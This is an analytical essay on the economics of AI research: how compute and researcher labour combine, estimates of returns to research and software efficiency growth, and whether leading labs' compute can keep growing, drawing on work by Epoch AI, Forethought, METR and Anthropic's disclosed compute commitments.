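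Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this overstates the similarity of the estimates in the first column. With a different method for compute prices, the estimate falls below 1, so compute and labour become mild complements. With data from 2020 onwards, it is less than one standard error above 1. The estimates in the second column are more consistent, but this is less reassuring because of how Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of experiments.

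### Why the two estimates differ

Both regressions use the same spending records, but they can lead to opposite conclusions, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. A laboratory's staff grows tenfold, wages double, and the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth. The laboratory increases both its experiment compute and the size of its largest training run 1,000-fold.

| | Compute in FLOP | Near-frontier experiments |
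|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1,000 times | unchanged |
| Price per unit | a tenth | 100 times |
| Price relative to wages | a twentieth | 50 times |
| Quantity per researcher | 100 times | a tenth |
| Implied elasticity | 1.54 | 0.59 |

Spending on experiment compute rises 100-fold while the wage bill rises 20-fold, so compute takes a larger share of the budget whether it is measured in FLOP or in near-frontier experiments. A FLOP has become cheaper, and a company spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper only if it can use that input in place of labour. A near-frontier experiment has become much more expensive, so a company that spends a growing share of its budget on such experiments must be unable to replace them with labour. As long as compute's share of spending rises, the choice of unit determines whether the elasticity of substitution between compute and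 labour comes out above or below 1.

To account for the size of the largest models, Whitfill and Wu add training compute, T, to the regression:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

They had no yearly figures for experiment compute (K), so they set it to a third of T for every company and every year. The ratio comes from press reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024. It is probably far too low, since Epoch AI estimates that K was about nine times T that year, but an error of the same proportion in every year would only change the constant.

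The bigger problem is that K/T is constant by assumption, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Replacing K with T/3 turns the left-hand side into ln T − ln L − ln 3. Since ln T is also on the right-hand side, the regression can fully account for the ln T on the left. The remaining variation is in how headcount relates to relative prices at a given level of training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects companies' hiring and no observed change in the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true K/T ratio has changed a lot.

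The assumption also affects the first estimate, which in effect uses training compute as a stand-in for experiment compute. This is less damaging because training compute at least varied.

Whitfill and Wu also argue against using FLOP. If FLOP were the right unit, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is weak evidence, because they calculated experiment compute from training compute, and controlling for part of the quantity being explained can distort an estimate even when the original model is correct.

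Both estimates also depend on companies choosing staff and compute to minimise the cost of research. A company might instead buy chips early because it expects a shortage, or hire fewer people than it wants because it can't train them fast enough. The estimates could also be distorted if researchers become more productive, raising both their wages and their use of compute. To address this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers to predict each company's relative wage. The resulting estimates were 2.77 and 0.13, close to the originals.

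A year later, both of them co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings "inconclusive" and says it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham add that the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps replacing some human labour with AI systems to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have to be very precise, because with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. Asking about a tenfold increase in labour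 would distinguish the two cases much better, since effort would rise to 1.8 times its original level in the first and 4.3 times in the second, but few managers have experienced a change that large.

### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

A test on a tiny model may not show what will improve a very large one. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the compute of the largest training run. A laboratory with 10^24 FLOP for experiments and a largest run of 10^23 FLOP can do 1,000 such experiments. If both figures grow 10,000-fold, it can still do only 1,000.

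The number of near-frontier experiments grows at the growth rate of experiment compute minus that of training compute. If experiment compute grew 3.3 times a year, like OpenAI's development compute, while the largest runs grew 4 to 5 times a year, the number of experiments fell by 18% to 34% a year. By 2025, it would have fallen to between a quarter and an eighteenth of its 2018 level, while experiment compute rose about 4,300-fold. The fall may not be real, because the two growth rates cover different sets of companies. At OpenAI, the number may have risen recently, because GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

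The best argument for measuring compute in near-frontier experiments is that complementarity between compute and labour makes little sense if compute is counted in FLOP. If compute grows 4 times a year and staff 1.6 times, the ratio of compute to staff rises nearly ten-thousand-fold in ten years. If the two started with equal weight and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, doubling compute again would raise a laboratory's research effort by less than 0.01%. The laboratory would have almost no reason to buy more chips for research, yet AI companies spend a great deal on them. Treating compute and labour as complements therefore requires a measure of compute that has not grown so much faster than labour. Counting near-frontier experiments meets this requirement and also explains the spending, because a company has to buy more compute every year just to run the same number of useful experiments.

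Forethought rejects the measure. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but Forethought argues that it did not.

This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it does not rule out milder complementarity, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time. The count for an individual laboratory may also have fallen less than the count for the world. A company that spends $1 million on a final run and $500,000 on experiments can afford 500 tests at a thousandth of the final run's size. If both budgets later grow a hundredfold, it can still afford 500 tests at a thousandth of the new final run's size. Estimates of software progress are also so imprecise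 that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

The other objection is that small experiments often predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by multiplying the number of experiments by a factor x. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x has no effect on growth. The number of useful experiments grows faster than the near-frontier count only if x rises, which requires researchers to learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the largest run. Forethought thinks this may be possible.

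The evidence on extrapolating from small experiments to large models is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that developing some innovations requires training large models, while others need very few total operations but may still need a lot of hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that innovations whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in small tests. Some might make a small model worse and a large one better. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was clear at the smaller of the two sizes tested, but a small experiment would have badly underestimated its value. An innovation that looks useless at small scale is a greater problem, because researchers would probably abandon it.

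Ho and Whitfill propose training models at a range of sizes to see how well new algorithms carry over from small runs to large ones. But testing whether the algorithms work at the frontier requires a frontier-sized run, which few organisations can afford.

Perfect complementarity looks unlikely even if large experiments are important. A laboratory with OpenAI's chips but researchers who worked ten times more slowly could not prepare enough experiments to keep the chips busy. Under perfect complementarity, extra chips would not help it at all. But the laboratory could use them to run each test at a larger size, or to search automatically through thousands of model designs. Both would help, though neither would fully make up for the slower researchers.

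### What each measure implies for past growth

The table applies the CES function to approximate figures for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. The calculation assumes that experiment compute grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and staff by a factor of 1.6, that the two inputs had equal weight in 2018, and that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

| Measure of compute | Elasticity | Effort in 2025 (2018 = 1) | Average growth rate per year |
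|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.58 | about 1,500 | 1.04 |
| FLOP | 1 | about 340 | 0.83 |
| FLOP | 0.5 | about 53 | 0.57 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 1 | 5.2 | 0.24 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When compute and labour grow exponentially at different rates, combined effort grows at a constant rate only if the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1. If the elasticity is above 1, the growth rate of effort moves towards that of the faster-growing input. With compute measured in FLOP and an elasticity of 2.58, it rises from 0.83 a year in 2018 to 1.16 in 2025. If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate of effort moves towards that of the slower-growing input. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls over the same period from 0.83 to 0.47, the growth rate of staff.

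If effort had grown at 0.77 a year until 2018 and then stopped growing, with λ at 1, the research stock in 2025 would have been 6.4 times its 2018 level, or 2.7 doublings. With steady growth in effort of 0.83 a year, it would have been about 340 times its 2018 level, or 8.4 doublings. The same improvement in software efficiency would therefore imply returns to research about three times as high in the first case as in the second.

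A forecaster who needs only the recent growth of effort can avoid estimating the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the effect of a small increase in an input is proportional to that input's share of spending. The growth rate of effort is then the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. This equals the growth rate of total research spending minus the average rise in input prices. The second formula is harder to use because no standard price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages do not.

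Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending and use 0.67 as the weight on compute, leaving 0.33 for labour. The worked example that gave growth in effort of 0.77 a year had these weights the other way round. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the same inputs give 1.08. For the period since late 2022, Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's compute growth at 1.3 a year and its staff growth at 0.85, so effort measured with FLOP grew at

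0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

or about 3.2 times a year. Using 59% or 75% for compute's share changes the result only to 1.12 or 1.19. The choice of unit matters far more. If the number of near-frontier experiments was constant, the first term disappears and effort grew at only 0.28 a year, or 1.3 times.

The truth probably lies between these figures, because useful experiments may need to grow with the largest training runs, but less than proportionally. Suppose that a 100-fold larger training run requires experiments only ten times as large. If training compute also grew at 1.3 a year, the number of useful experiments grew at 0.65 and effort at 0.72, so effort doubled roughly every year. This scaling of experiments with training runs is only an illustration, and measuring it would narrow the range more than a better estimate of spending shares would.

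## How much progress has a larger research stock bought?

How much software improves as the research stock grows depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the stock doubles. Central estimates of r for AI software mostly fall between 0.8 and 1.9, and the ranges around them run from about 0.4 to 3.6. The spread is wide because researchers disagree about how fast software has improved and what counts as research effort.

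### Dividing one growth rate by another

Most estimates follow *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared how fast technologies improved with how fast the research behind them grew. If both grow steadily, the ideas-production law gives

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for over four decades, a growth rate of about 0.35 a year. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, so effort grew at about 0.067 a year. Dividing 0.35 by 0.067 gives an r of about 5.

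Ideas still became much harder to find, since each unit of effort added an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as it did in 1971. A high r means efficiency grew much faster than effort, which can happen even while each researcher achieves less.

Bloom and colleagues found an r of 0.32 for the whole American economy, which means that doubling productivity takes about nine times the research stock. Epoch AI repeated the calculation and got 0.25, in which case doubling productivity would take 16 times the stock. Because r differs so much between fields, AI software needs its own estimate.

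### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record how much each update improves its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. The researchers converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and compared the total with the number of tests the project had run. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value above 1.

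They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true). For each field, they started with a broad range of plausible values for r and updated it using the one average rate of improvement available. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result.

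The figures for these fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision figure refers to the compute needed for training, the reinforcement learning figure to how much practice a system needs, and the chess figure to the compute needed to run the program. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, nevertheless uses a single value of about 1.25, based on results across these fields.

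Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to counts of published papers and got medians of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. They put little trust in either, because paper counts are a flawed measure of effort and the method assumes software improved at a constant rate. λ was also above 1 in some earlier estimates of this kind, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider that unrealistic, but hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent.

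They also estimated r for OpenAI from its compute and staff. With software efficiency growing at 1.1 a year and effort at 1.15, r is about 0.95, half their paper-based estimate for language models.

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
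| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's compute and staff | about 0.95 | not given |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Language models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought | AI software | Researchers, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

Forethought's figure is for a future in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought derived it by making five adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision.

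| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the greater capability that efficient training buys | 2.8 |
| Add improvements in post-training | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Let returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. To adjust for the scale of hardware, Forethought compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which held performance at a fixed level, found that it doubled every 16 months, so Forethought multiplies r by 9/16. Other steps are mostly judgement. For instance, the doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest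 2.5.

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. It is the wrong figure for a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing and wants to predict training efficiency. The post-training adjustment is the most clearly relevant of the five to that forecast, and alone would raise r from 1.4 to about 2.

### How fast has software improved?

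The rate of software progress is the biggest source of uncertainty about r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed compute and human labour by varying six inputs. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs.

The lowest estimates of progress for language models, by Ho and colleagues (2024) and by Whitfill and colleagues, are about 3x a year. A later paper by Ho and colleagues (2025) gives 6x, 10x or 20x a year, depending on the method. Scher's overall guess (2025) is 20x a year. The table uses the figures Epoch AI collected.

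| Estimate | Multiple per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. One approach is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least training compute, and measure how fast that compute fell over time. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold gain in training efficiency in a month, which compounds to about 240 million-fold over a year.

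The other approach fits a statistical model to many systems at once, so the answer depends on the model's assumptions. In one paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of their estimate.

The estimates also differ in what they count as software. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if an analyst leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Estimates limited to pre-training exclude gains from post-training, which were roughly tenfold for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. Developers may also tune their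 models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Growth in training compute also inflates the estimates. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their comparison of the Transformer and the LSTM to 10^23 FLOP, where a modern Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. That is equivalent to a gain of 2.23 times a year, but most of it came from switching to the Transformer and better balancing model size and training data, and the benefits of both changes grow with scale.

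Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b largely avoids the problem of scale, because the two models used about the same amount of training compute. gpt-oss-20b did far better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI infers 2- to 5-fold progress a year from this result and the scores of other GPT models. This is only one case on one test, but it suggests that the estimate of 3 is reasonable and 20 is too high, at least for pre-training.

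For AI systems that do research, the relevant quantity is the compute needed to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. That estimate relies on the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, so the paper combines it with three estimates for training to get a factor of 2.5 a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a doubling of efficiency every six months, or a factor of 4 a year, for both training and running models.

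### The same progress with different measures of effort

Suppose software efficiency triples every year, a continuous growth rate of 1.10. Dividing that rate by the growth rate of research effort gives r. If effort is measured by headcount, growing 1.6-fold a year, r is 1.10 ÷ 0.47, or about 2.3. If effort is measured by compute, growing 4-fold a year, r is about 0.8. A mix with a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on compute grows at a rate of 0.77, which gives an r of about 1.4.

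All three values fit the same history, and all three predict that software efficiency will keep tripling every year if compute and staff keep growing at their past rates. Their predictions differ if those growth rates change. If compute stops growing while hiring continues, software progress eventually falls to zero in the compute-only model but does not slow in the headcount-only model.

In the mixed model, only the labour part of effort still grows when compute is fixed. Each doubling of labour then produces about 0.95 doublings of efficiency (0.67 × 1.4). This return depends heavily on how the model weights labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill put two-thirds of the weight on compute, so they cut their estimates of r to a third when compute is fixed. Even their estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to about 0.6.

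| Software progress, multiple per year | r, headcount only | r, compute only | r, labour weight 0.67 | Return to labour, weight 0.67 | Return to labour, weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The bottom row probably overstates r. The estimates near 10 mostly describe recent years, when laboratories' staff grew by more than a factor of 1.6 a year. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for the growth of effort at OpenAI since late 2022, progress of 10 times a year implies an r of 2.0.

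A fixed stock of chips may also support a growing number of experiments. Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past. If every doubling of efficiency also let a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs would grow and the full r of 1.4 would apply. If useful experiments have to stay near the size of the largest runs, the r that applies depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which nobody has measured reliably.

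The value 1 matters when AI systems do the research. Suppose doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the return to labour is above 1, each doubling of the stock more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. If the return is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Values of r close to 1 are hard to tell apart in practice. With Forethought's median allowance for the losses from parallel work, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling of efficiency about 3% quicker than the last, and an r of 0.95 makes it about 1% slower. As long as people do the research and their numbers depend on hiring, an r of 1 has no special importance, and a slightly higher r means slightly faster progress.

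### Why ten years of data give only one ratio

Suppose an analyst has ten years of perfect data, in which software efficiency, compute and staff all grew at constant rates. On a logarithmic scale these are three straight lines, and their slopes contain all the information about growth. With w as the weight on labour, the law connects the slopes in a single equation:

1.10 = r × (0.47 × w + 1.39 × (1 − w))

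The equation has two unknowns, so many pairs of values fit it exactly, such as r = 2.3 and w = 1, r = 1.4 and w = 0.67, r = 1.0 and w = 0.33, or r = 0.8 and w = 0. Another ten years of steady growth would not rule out any of these pairs.

Other explanations fit the data just as well. If each doubling of training compute raises measured efficiency by 0.4 doublings because existing methods work better at larger scale, then half of the progress does not come from new research, and r in the mixed model falls from 1.4 to 0.7. The 0.4 is illustrative, but Epoch AI warns that existing models leave out this effect and may greatly overstate the returns to research. Even a model in which software efficiency triples every year regardless of research effort would match the data.

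Steady growth also prevents us from estimating λ and β separately. In the mixed model, λ = 1 with β = 0.70 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.35 both give software progress of 3 times a year. If the laboratory then stopped increasing its effort, after one year progress would have slowed to 1.9 times a year in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Current measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference.

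Growth rates do change in real data, and a change in the growth of one input can help distinguish between the explanations. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, its annual headcount growth rose from a factor of about 1.35 to 2.3. Suppose that software had been improving by a factor of 3 a year until then, and that compute growth did not change. Once the research stock had adjusted, annual software progress should have risen to a factor of about 21 if only headcount matters, risen to between 5 and 6 in the mixed model, or stayed at 3 if only compute matters.

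Published estimates cover that whole range. Epoch AI thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, which would be evidence against the compute-only model. But reasoning models arrived in the same period, and nobody knows how much of any speed-up came from extra staff rather than from that one unusually productive idea.

If compute growth slowed while hiring continued, analysts would have a better test, because the headcount and compute models make opposite predictions in that case. They could also learn from a chip shortage that hit only one laboratory, by comparing its progress with that of its rivals. But the laboratory could still copy its rivals' methods, so the comparison would understate how much compute matters.

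### Evidence from fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, removes one of these complications. Every entry must reach the same performance on the same eight chips, so a faster time can't come from more or better hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

METR (2026) estimated the human effort behind these records. Its researchers interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the hours behind each change from the code and discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own where the two could be compared, so the researchers multiplied them by 1.58. The total came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

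After the first $50,000 or so, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, and this number stayed roughly stable while training speed doubled. Taken literally, this means β is close to zero and ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates of hours are also weak. For example, one contributor reported spending 40 hours on a change that the AI model estimated at about 7.

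The same figures can also give a low r. From that point to the end, cumulative spending on the speedrun rose fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000, while training time fell by 57%, making training 2.3 times as fast. Dividing the logarithm of the speedup by the logarithm of the growth in spending gives an r of about 0.5. But the contributors also drew on published research, especially at the start. If that research was worth another $250,000, the stock rose only from $300,000 to $500,000, and r is about 1.65. The estimate of r therefore depends on the size of the starting stock, which nobody has measured.

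Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had earlier compared the speedrun's gains with the number of lines of code contributors changed. Because the gains got smaller and took more code, he argued that a rapid software-driven acceleration was unlikely unless AI systems become vastly faster researchers than people. Critics replied that lines of code are a poor measure of labour, and that the law predicts a straight line only when both efficiency and cumulative effort are plotted on logarithmic scales. Kwa's charts plotted effort on a linear scale, where the law predicts a flattening curve for any r, so the flattening alone can't show whether r is above or below 1.

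The speedrun fixes the hardware for each entry, but not the compute that contributors use to test ideas. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on it, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. That may not be true of frontier models, where a single test can cost millions of dollars.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill propose setting research budgets at random and comparing how much the researchers improve the software, but Ho and Whitfill would randomise only compute. This would separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that grew at the same time. Whitfill and Wu say in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that they plan randomised trials of this kind.

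Such a trial could measure the weights on compute and labour, and perhaps λ, within a few months. It would reveal much less about β, because a few months of work adds little to a large research stock. To measure β, researchers would have to follow a project until its stock had multiplied several times. That is practical for a young project like the speedrun, but slow and expensive for a frontier laboratory.

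Other experiments could improve the estimate of software progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how much of it comes from better data, by training models on old and new data with the same algorithms. Epoch AI suggests using much larger models to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of old and new algorithms. Their LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, a millionth of the scale to which they extrapolated. Larger tests would show how much of the measured progress comes from training compute and so should not count towards r.

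AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Those shares would replace the guessed weights of 0.33 and 0.67. With software progress at 3x a year, the choice of weights alone moves the return to labour from 0.3 to 0.95.

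## How long can compute and headcount keep growing at past rates?

Compute at the leading laboratories will probably keep growing at close to its past rate through 2027, because the companies have already signed contracts for much of the capacity. Growth after that is far less certain. OpenAI's compute, and probably Anthropic's, has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips because the companies have taken a larger share of that supply, and their share can't keep rising this way for more than a few years. Hiring may reach a limit too, though there is less evidence about when.

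### Contracts already signed

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). About half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

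Anthropic spent about $21.7 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, and the $70.7 billion in payments due over the following year is 3.3 times as much. Part of that increase has already happened. In the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year, and the payments due are 1.8 times that.

From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the signed commitments average about $117 billion a year. If spending kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about $230 billion in the year to September 2028 and $770 billion the year after. The contracts therefore can't show that growth will continue past 2027, but they don't show that it will stop, because Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and hasn't yet needed to order most of what it might use in 2029.

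Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, out of a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion, is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* lists another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that the total excludes. The table gives Infobae's figures for the largest suppliers. Some of the terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* and from the analyst Patience.

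| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion to 2033 | payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | $110 billion to 2036 | payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
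| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion to 2033 | depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion to 2034 | Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract |

Either company may end the agreements they signed in May 2026 by giving notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), so SpaceX could take back its chips to use for its own models.

Anthropic can pay its near-term bills. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Its stock-market listing in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These sums total more than three times the payments due in the year to September 2027.

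OpenAI's plans also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's data centres will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with about 3 a year from 2023 to 2025.

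Newer chips also do more computing per unit of power. In 2024 and 2025, this raised OpenAI's computing capacity by about a third a year on top of the growth in power. If that continues, 2.5-fold annual growth in power would mean about 3.4-fold annual growth in computing capacity, down from about 4-fold in those two years. Most of the slowdown would come in 2027. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and going from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts in 2027 would increase its computing capacity about 2.9 times.

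### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world total because the leading laboratories started with a fairly small share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced laboratories probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show on social media.

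In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

The date depends on which laboratories a forecaster includes and how many chips are running. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The estimates it published for each laboratory in September 2026 add up to about 2.9 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and 6.1 million for all five laboratories. The table applies the same growth rates to those figures.

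| Laboratories | Chips in operation | Share at end of 2025 | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 16 million | 18% | early 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 12 million | 24% | early 2030 |
| All five | 16 million | 38% | mid-2028 |
| All five | 12 million | 51% | mid-2027 |

The lower rows probably give dates that are too early, because they assume that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division also quadruple their compute every year, although Epoch AI doesn't know how fast compute at DeepMind or Meta's laboratory is growing. The 80% share is only a convenient stopping point. Competition for chips would push up prices well before then, and chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI published its article.

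Once the laboratories' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and planned similar growth for 2026. If chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, the world's compute would eventually grow about 2.2-fold a year. Slowing from 4-fold to 3-fold annual growth would lower the laboratories' logarithmic growth rate by about a fifth, and slowing to 2.2-fold would lower it by more than two-fifths.

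Keeping growth at 4 times a year would then require capital spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

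If spending stopped rising, the world's stock of compute would keep growing, but its growth rate would fall gradually, as would that of the research stock. Suppose compute triples in one year, and chipmakers then receive the same amount of money every year while their chips improve by 30% annually. If no chips wear out, the stock of compute grows by a factor of 1.9 in the next year, then 1.6, then 1.5.

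### Lead times, chips and power

Larger data centres generally take longer to plan and build. Edelman and Ho argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that this alone would slow the growth of compute, and Whitfill and colleagues cite their article as a reason to expect a slowdown.

A company that wants to quadruple its compute every year must order enough today to reach 8 times its current capacity if it has to order 18 months ahead, 16 times if the wait is two years, and 64 times if it is three. It has to find the money, or a supplier willing to take the risk, before it knows whether customers will want that much. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, equivalent to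 about $68 billion a year.

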